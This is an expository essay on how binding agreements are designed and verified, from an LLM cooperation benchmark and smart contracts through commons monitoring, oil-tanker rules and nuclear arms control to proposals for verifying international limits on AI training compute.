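Language models can read the rules of a game and propose contracts, so researchers can use them to compare devices cheaply. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the returns, and a traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by undercutting the other's price. The six were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step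 reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximize its own points.

The researchers first ran the games unchanged and then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each model saw its new partner's record. A fuller version also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, the models drafted proposals, voted on them and then decided whether to use the winning proposal. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

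In the results below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates fully. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | Payoff after users switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
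| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half its decisions, though it free-rode about 80 per cent of the time in the public goods game.

Contracts and mediation had the best averages, but the order of the top three is uncertain because the error margins are wide (±0.14 for repetition and ±0.08 for mediation). Much of contracts' advantage over mediation came from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts were simpler to use once someone had written a good one. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts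 made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did.

The gains were sometimes unequal. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without paying each other, while Claude averaged only 0.56.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners changed. The models were less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no record, which defeats the purpose of a reputation. They also did worse when they could see further back, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may handle long histories badly. In theory, the fuller form of reputation can support cooperation as well as the other mechanisms can, provided the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so the scores partly measure how easily the models found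 the better equilibrium.

These results don't show that contracts would work better than repetition between states, because the computer carried out every contract and every mediator's plan exactly, and states lack reliable enforcement. Repetition needs no enforcer, and it did almost as well as contracts once users had abandoned the models that played badly. People may also respond differently from the models. In the closest comparable experiment with human players, which used a different game, people tended to give more when help went to third parties than when they dealt directly with each other. The models were also told to maximize their own points, so we can infer little from their defection about what they would do without that instruction.

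A simulation like this is more useful for testing a draft rule. If a clause confuses six language models, or one of them finds a loophole, the drafters can fix it before trying it on people. The results apply more directly to AI agents that actually trade with one another.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The program moves digital money when certain conditions hold, and its users can set it up so that nobody can stop it. The five firms could lock their deposits in one without having to trust a bank.

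In 2023 Sun and colleagues, several of whom worked for blockchain organizations, proposed smart contracts as a testing ground for cooperation between AI agents, because people were already using them with real money at stake. They acknowledged weaknesses, including that whoever puts the transactions in order can see them before they take effect. If a large purchase is about to push up a price, that person can buy just before it and sell just after. The program still runs as written, but the trader who placed the large order gets a worse price.

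Users also need to know that a program ran as promised. Cryptographic proofs can establish this, but at the time they made even small neural networks 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore relied on people to watch for cheating and penalize it. Sun and colleagues argue that this approach is weak when a single breach can bring an enormous gain, and they mention losses of $20 million from incidents that exploited this weakness.

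Disputes over transaction ordering have since reached the courts. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged two brothers with taking about $25 million by tricking trading programs that profited from such ordering. Their trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree.

Facts outside the ledger are harder to verify. A smart contract can check that a deposit has arrived but not whether a firm has raced, so someone has to report it. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on Polymarket, a prediction market, over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket and trousers that many news organizations called a suit. The holders of a digital token, who vote on disputed outcomes, decided that the answer was no. Whether a company has been developing AI too fast would be much harder to settle, and the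 people reporting it would face more pressure.

### When the promise turns out to be a mistake

Suppose the five firms commit themselves and then discover that restraint costs each of them 5.5, not 3.5. One firm's restraint is still worth only 5 to all of them together, so full restraint leaves each with −0.5, whereas each would get 0 if they all raced. But if each has a deposit of 5 at stake, they all continue to show restraint, because a firm that races gains only 4.5 before forfeiting its deposit. A deposit of 3 doesn't solve the problem either, because each firm then gains by racing whatever the others do, so all five forfeit their deposits and end up with −3. The firms need a way to cancel the arrangement and get their deposits back.

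The side-payment contract works better when this mistake is made. A firm that races saves 4.5 and pays its rivals 4, so they all race. Each pays 4 and receives 4, and everybody ends up with 0. The payment equals the harm that racing does to the other firms, so a firm breaks its promise only when restraint costs it more than the whole group gains from it. But the drafters have to know the size of that harm in advance, and the payment doesn't account for the danger to anyone outside the group.

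Automatic responses can also turn a small error into a large one. A mediator that races whenever one firm drops out will race even if that firm went bankrupt or filled in a form wrongly.

Negotiators can design a binding promise so that it can be corrected later. The members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds even those who voted against it. Allowing parties to relax a promise is riskier, because a party that merely regrets it will argue that circumstances have changed. Short commitments limit how long a mistake can last, but a firm also knows when it will next be free to race. If its rivals need two years to catch up, a promise that it renews every year gives them little protection.

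## Monitoring compliance

A fine or a forfeited deposit deters a firm only if it expects to be caught breaking the agreement. Monitoring means collecting information about whether parties keep to an agreement. Verification is monitoring whose findings rivals can rely on even when they do not trust one another. Villagers who share a forest can often manage with ordinary monitoring, but states that might go to war usually need verification.

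### How much detection is enough

A firm that races while the others hold back gains 2.5 a period. If monitors catch it with probability p and it then pays a penalty F, it expects to lose p × F, so p × F must be at least 2.5 to deter racing. A 25 per cent chance of detection therefore requires a penalty of 10. Inspectors who always recognize racing during a visit could achieve that chance by visiting each firm in one period out of four, as long as the firm can't predict the visits. But each firm would then have to put up a deposit of 10, which is more than all five firms together gain from a period of full restraint.

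False accusations raise the required penalty further. Suppose monitors also accuse an honest firm in 5 per cent of periods. Racing then raises a firm's chance of paying the penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to be 12.5. An honest firm would lose an average of 0.625 per period to false accusations, out of the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

If nobody can collect a penalty, the firms can still threaten to race permanently once they catch someone racing. A firm that keeps the agreement gets 1.5 every period, which is worth 1.5/(1 − δ) today, where δ is its discount factor. A firm that races gets 4 for the n periods before the others find out and 0 afterwards, which is worth 4(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if δⁿ is 0.625 or more, so the discount factor has to be at least 0.625 if the others find out after one period, about 0.79 if it takes them two and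 about 0.92 if it takes them six. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement if discovery took four periods but break it if discovery took five.

Monitors may instead have the same chance of catching a racer in every period. Fairly poor monitoring can then be enough to restrain patient firms. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 will hold back if the chance of being caught in each period is at least 19 per cent, while a less patient firm, with a discount factor of 0.8, will hold back only if it is at least 42 per cent.

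All this assumes that the other parties can still respond when they discover a violation. The response window is the time between that discovery and the point when a response would be too late. In a race to be first, there may be no response window.

### Neighbours who watch one another

Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles for lasting commons are broader than particular rules, which varied widely between communities. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 later studies relevant to the principles and coded 77 cases. They split three of the principles in two. In the table, a case fits a principle if the community followed it and succeeded, or didn't follow it and failed.

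| Ostrom's principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource itself has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. The rules on use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
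| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Governments accept the users' right to organize | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger ones, in layers | 34 | 17 |

Who monitors seems to matter even more than whether anyone does. Of the 28 communities whose monitors were users or answered to them, 27 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 10 whose monitors were neither users nor accountable to them. Cox and colleagues describe two guarded forests in Nepal. At Jylachitti, users paid and supervised the guards. At Dhulkhel, the local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much timber. Monitoring can also take almost no effort. Farmers on one Peruvian irrigation system water one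 section of land at a time, so everybody can see who is taking what.

Critics complain that Ostrom's principles are too rigid, especially about boundaries. Herders in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go. Most of that criticism came from theoretical papers, and the studies with data were more supportive of the principles. But the cases in those studies are not a random sample, few of them cover every principle, and the coding depends on the judgement of whoever wrote up the case.

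It is also hard to tell what causes what. One Indian study in the review found healthier forests where villages had employed a guard for more months. Another, of 95 forests, found that forests with guards were in worse condition. The second team attributed this to villagers hiring a guard when their forest is already in trouble.

Random assignment deals with this problem. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports six trials that introduced monitoring in 400 communities in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda and compared them with 347 others. Purohit's research brief of the same title describes the design. Three trials concerned forests, two groundwater, and the Chinese one polluted urban water. Local monitors were trained and paid to report every month or quarter for at least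 a year, and residents were shown the results. The researchers measured the resources directly, through forest loss, water pollutants and the electricity that wells used.

In five of the countries, at least 80 per cent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter, but far fewer did in Brazil. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* attributes this partly to the difficulty of coordinating the community or its leaders, and Purohit adds that some of the sensors didn't work everywhere.

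Pooled results from the six trials show that monitoring reduced the use of the resource and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction. The effects were modest, and largest where overuse had been worst. People's willingness to protect the resource themselves rose in Liberia but fell in Peru. A year is too short to show whether communities would keep monitoring once the payments stopped. Because the programme combined training, pay and publicity, the trials can't show which of them mattered.

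Even so, this evidence is much better than the case studies, and it is less favourable to community monitoring. Outsiders can start such monitoring, and it helps a little. The effect may be small partly because the common programme added no new penalties.

### Limiting something that monitors can see

Some promises are nearly impossible to check as written, and rewording them can help more than hiring inspectors. Oil tankers are the best-known example. In the early 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo would wash some of its tanks with sea water, fill others with ballast water, and pump the oily mixture overboard before it reached port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, estimates that an average ship lost about 400 tons of oil per voyage this way, and that the world's tankers lost a million tons or more a year. Governments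 eventually tried to stop these discharges with two sets of rules at once.

One set of rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Near the coast, a captain could release only water with no visible oil. Farther out, the limit was 60 litres of oil a mile, and the total for a voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, or about 7 tons for an average tanker. To catch a violation on the high seas, a patrol had to see the ship discharging, and then only the country where the ship was registered could prosecute. Inspectors in oil-exporting ports had an easier test, because a tanker that arrived with clean tanks must have dumped its oil on the way. But an exporting country had little to gain by making trouble for the ships that came to collect its oil.

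The other set required equipment. Depending on their age, large tankers had to have separate tanks for ballast water, a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of sea water, or both. An inspector in any port could check for the equipment and hold a ship that lacked it. The owner decides about ballast tanks only once, when ordering the ship, while a captain can break a discharge limit on every voyage.

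The shipping industry much preferred the discharge limits. Separate ballast tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Judging by cost alone, one would expect owners to respect the discharge limits and dodge the equipment rules. They did the reverse. Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. The comparison is unusually clean, because both sets of rules covered the same countries over the same years and both gave people strong economic reasons to cheat. (The $17,000 was no great comfort to an independent tanker owner, since the oil belonged to somebody else.)

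Governments wanted less oil in the sea, and checked ships' equipment as a proxy. This is a good proxy because a ship with separate ballast tanks has much less oily water to get rid of. With a bad proxy, every ship could pass inspection while the sea got no cleaner. The five firms also have to choose a proxy, because nobody can inspect "racing" directly. An inspector might be able to count machines, and for AI developers the obvious things to count are chips and data centres.

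### Why rivals refuse inspectors

Two states in an arms race could keep the same balance of power for less money if both limited their weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a state could remove the fear by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, so a visit to check that a base has no banned missiles also shows them how to attack the base.

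An agreement's monitoring must meet two requirements, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both. It must catch cheating often enough and soon enough to deter it (the transparency requirement). It must also not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

The five firms illustrate the security requirement. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the agreement forever is worth 15 to each firm. A firm that openly breaks it gets 4 once and nothing later. Suppose, though, that inspections have taught the firm trade secrets worth 1.3 a period in the race that follows. Breaking the agreement is then worth 4 + 9 × 1.3, or 15.7, which is more than keeping it, so the inspections have given the firm a reason to break the agreement they were supposed to protect.

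Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only cheating, the two states in their model could always reach an agreement, even when one could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. Perfect monitoring would leave the slow state no worse off than without an agreement, and both would save money. Some level of monitoring short of perfect would always be enough. So in the model, the states fail to reach an agreement because inspections would also reveal secrets kept alongside the weapons. The problem is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and for secretive governments that keep such weapons on military bases.

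Large warships were easy to monitor in the 1920s. The Washington and London naval treaties limited them without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and spies or newspapers would report it. The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft, since a factory that made airliners could soon be making bombers. Inspections could have solved this problem, as the Allies had shown in defeated Germany, but Britain didn't want anyone to see how far its military stocks had run down. The head of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

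In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both protected him and hid the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman claim that without this trade-off "the war would have been avoided", but no one can know that, since some American leaders had other reasons for wanting him gone.

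In principle, a neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would remove the trade-off. But a state might not trust an inspector to be neutral, since the CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, which were supposed to be neutral too.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and historians have other explanations, such as domestic politics and the hope of superiority.

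### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after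 the treaty came into force.

Governments later spent years drafting an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that they would put defence and company secrets at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft failed both requirements.

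The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, did better with a similar problem. Satellites could count silos, but these missiles travelled on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories.

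In the second round of talks, the United States proposed permanent inspection of a single missile factory. A sensor at the exit would detect banned missiles without revealing details of the permitted ones. Everyone understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to cover up waste and incompetence. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles.

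The contrast isn't a clean test of inspections, because missiles are much easier to find than bacterial cultures. Mikhail Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted an agreement for other reasons. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role, arguing in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

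The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

### Nuclear limits after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed.

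No binding limit has replaced New START. Russia offered to keep to the old limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have expired in August. But Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* says the two countries have had neither a tacit understanding nor negotiations since the treaty lapsed.

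The United States wants any new treaty to include China, but China insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. Russia wants the British and French arsenals to count as well, and France said in March that it would stop publishing the size of its own. When the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

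The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite. But they can't see how many warheads each missile carries, and either side could add warheads to the missiles it already has. New START's inspectors used to check this on a few missiles at a time. The host country covered the warheads first so that the inspectors could count them without learning their shape.

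### Confirming a warhead without seeing it

Counting covered objects doesn't prove that they are warheads. A treaty that required states to dismantle warheads would need such proof, because otherwise a state could hand over dummies and keep the real ones. But a measurement detailed enough to expose a dummy would normally also reveal how the real warhead is built.

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way around this in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

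Inspectors begin with a warhead they have reason to believe is real, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile, and use it as a template. They then check whether another object, which the host says is a warhead of the same type, matches it. Neutrons pass through each object into a bank of detectors on the far side. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside.

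To prevent this, the host loads the detectors beforehand with the negative of that picture. Suppose the agreed total is 1,000 at every detector. Where a real warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host preloads 700, and where it lets 600 through, the host preloads 400. After the test, every detector behind a real warhead reads 1,000, give or take random variation, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets only 200 neutrons through where it should let 300, that detector reads 900.

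A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the negative of the dummy instead. So the host has to prepare two banks of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the template and which behind the object in question. If the host has prepared one bank to suit a dummy, there is a 50 per cent chance that the inspectors will put it behind the real warhead, where it gives the wrong readings. The chance of cheating undetected through five rounds is about 3 per cent. The method protects only an honest host's secrets, because a wrong reading shows the inspectors something about what is inside.

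The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston built a working version and used it to compare arrangements of metal cubes. Comparing actual warheads would be harder, partly because both sides would have to trust the same equipment.

The method also depends on the template being a real warhead. If the inspectors chose a dummy as the template, every matching dummy would pass. The method cannot find warheads that the host never declared, so inspectors would still have to search for them in places the host might have good reason to keep closed.

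## Verifying limits on AI development

Inspectors verifying limits on AI development would have less physical evidence to check than nuclear inspectors do. A trained AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives, and researchers who know how to make one can take that knowledge elsewhere. Most proposals therefore have inspectors monitor the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

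### What inspectors would have to find out

Governments might promise to test every powerful model before releasing it, to keep training runs below a certain size, or to stop developing new models altogether. Much of the checking would be the same in each case, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, because inspectors have to know which models, data and code a developer used before they can test any of them. The job comes down to four questions:

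- Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there data centres that nobody declared?

A government that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to find. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation at a declared data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, the government will build a hidden site, so the agreement's effectiveness depends on the lower figure.

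Computing hardware, which specialists call compute, is easier to track than the other ingredients of AI. Algorithms and data take up little space, so they are easy to hide. Electricity is easy to measure but has many other uses. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could track new chips from the time they are made. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also singles out compute because the most advanced systems require it.

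Chips are a proxy for dangerous AI development, as ballast tanks were for oil discharged into the sea. The proxy fails if developers learn to build dangerous models with little computing power, and Baker and colleagues concede that a cap on training may not cover the harm governments want to prevent.

### Layers of checking

Inspectors would start by finding the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes visits in which they count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. These visits could begin at once if governments let the inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for declaring the sites when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. But existing sales records won't lead inspectors to every chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security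 Priority* (2025), a working paper from an American think tank, judged that smugglers were probably bringing large volumes of AI chips into China.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. A data centre used to answer customers' questions may look exactly like one used to train a forbidden model. To tell them apart, inspectors could ask the developer for a record of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model saved at several stages. They would then rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether they got the same result.

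They would also check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the chips did. A data centre that runs 10,000 chips for 90 days uses 900,000 chip-days. If the declared work explains only 700,000 of them and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, the operator has to explain the other 200,000, which is equivalent to about 2,200 chips working in secret for the whole period. Smaller violations could fall within the margin of error, and a developer might forge records that pass the rerun. Baker and colleagues list tests for such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

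Network taps would make forgery harder by copying the data that passes between chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator first commits to a record of this traffic, so that nobody can alter it later. Computers with no outside connection then check random samples. The design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, a considerable advantage when one side makes most of the chips.

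No developer will want a rival government to read its code. The proposed solution is a small group of computers that both sides have physically secured. They would take in a great deal of information but output only a short verdict, much as the preloaded neutron detectors confirm that a warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Somebody still has to build these computers and persuade both sides that they don't leak information.

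Features built into chips could also help with verification. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could log the chip's work. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without revealing it to each other. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute used the technology in a pilot to test models confidentially with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions. A government with physical access to the chips and years to work on them is much harder to defend against than an ordinary hacker.

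Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. They work best against large projects, where somebody may report a violation or two people may give conflicting accounts. But even a large project can stay mostly hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates the methods a country can use alone from those that need access or special hardware. But an agency may be unable to share what it finds without revealing how it collected that evidence.

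| Layer | What exists | What is still a design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip declarations and counts | Sales records and ordinary counting | Chips that can prove their location to a rival |
| Site inspection | Visits and cameras | Server cases that a state can't secretly open |
| Records of training runs | Developers' own records | Tests that forged records can't pass, and jointly secured computers to run them |
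| Devices attached to chips | Some components that may be suitable | Network taps and power sensors that both sides have vetted |
| Features inside chips | Secure boot and Confidential Computing in some commercial chips | Versions that can resist a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Methods from other fields | An international programme that protects AI staff |
| Intelligence | National agencies | A way to share findings that rivals would accept |

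Several imperfect layers of verification can add up to a good system. If six layers each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, there would be an 88 per cent chance that at least one caught it. In practice the failures would often be related. A power meter in a declared data centre can't detect a hidden data centre, and a government that can keep its staff quiet weakens both interviews and whistleblowing.

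Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but their working paper had not been formally peer reviewed. They also thought a state could evade the technical layers of verification until research had made substantial progress. The layers that are ready now are the ones whose effectiveness is hardest to predict.

### Two draft agreements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains a treaty that MIRI's governance team drafted to postpone such AI, for decades if necessary. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could independently verify the other's compliance.

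The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025, took about four and five times the upper limit, respectively. MIRI's team set the limits this low because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms improve each year and get more out of the same amount of computing.

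Low limits are also harder to verify. If a chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a thousand chips would reach the upper limit in less than 12 days, and 16 would reach the lower one in about a week. The methods Baker and colleagues describe are meant for thousands of chips running for months, but two thousand chips running for two months would do about ten times as much computing as the treaty allows. MIRI's team would deal with this by moving existing chips into monitored facilities and tracking every new one.

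The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such research, because a few people can do it without a data centre.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their scheme the world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might leak secrets. They think the scheme would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that the political will is missing. The version they published in July 2026 has the same caveat.

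The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, released a different proposal that month, called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) described its aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They let AI advance up to a limit that they raise together, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and resume it in 2040.

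*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander 2026) describes how the two governments would check each other, though Alexander helped write the plan and so is not a neutral source. The governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and look for large data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Finally, they would move the chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit, where companies would continue to train and sell AI. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also helped write the plan, estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, according to an 80,000 Hours summary of his views, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change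 the ending*.

Plan A forecasts that 98.5 per cent of existing chips will be found and assumes that each government will use the rest to cheat. It estimates that a secret project with so little hardware would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The plan has an end date partly for this reason and partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down over time. *Additional research for Plan A* calls its analysis of secret projects a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions about it.

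### How long a pause can last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a model of a leading country and a follower to work out what a plan of this kind needs for both countries to join and keep to it voluntarily. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgements that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

The follower needs longer than six months because it advances both through its own research and by learning what the leader has already worked out. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn as the gap closes. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant rate, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month and u is the ratio of learning to own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9 and δ is about 0.13, catching up takes 12 months. In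 the full model, where research speeds up over time, learning from the leader supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips for their customers, and their compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times as much compute makes research twice as fast, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. The later in the pause a follower starts cheating, the faster it catches up, and the less time the leader has to find out and respond, even though the gap looks the same.

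The countries' choice is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one races while the other stays paused, the one that races gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If the cheating is caught in time, the other country starts racing again and both get 1.0.

A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so cheating breaks even on average when the chance of being caught is about 32 per cent. If monitors find a secret programme at a rate of m a month, their chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This chance reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383, so a shorter window requires a higher rate of detection.

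Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 times m. A pause raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so a country will accept monitoring only up to a rate of 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, the window has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost to each country | What is left of the gain of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
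| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

After month 18.9, when the catch-up time passes 6.89 months, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden on each country would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Fudenberg and Koh also found that a pact fails if secret work can go on too long, and Gan adds that the tolerable delay gets shorter as chips accumulate.

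Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a good deal:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

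Shared safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Applying that cut to the 10 per cent risk Gan assumes in the game raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to about 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. At the lower monitoring cost, cooperation doesn't actually break down at month 31.8, because too little of the pause remains for a cheat to catch up before it ends, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window has to be 13.79 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day.

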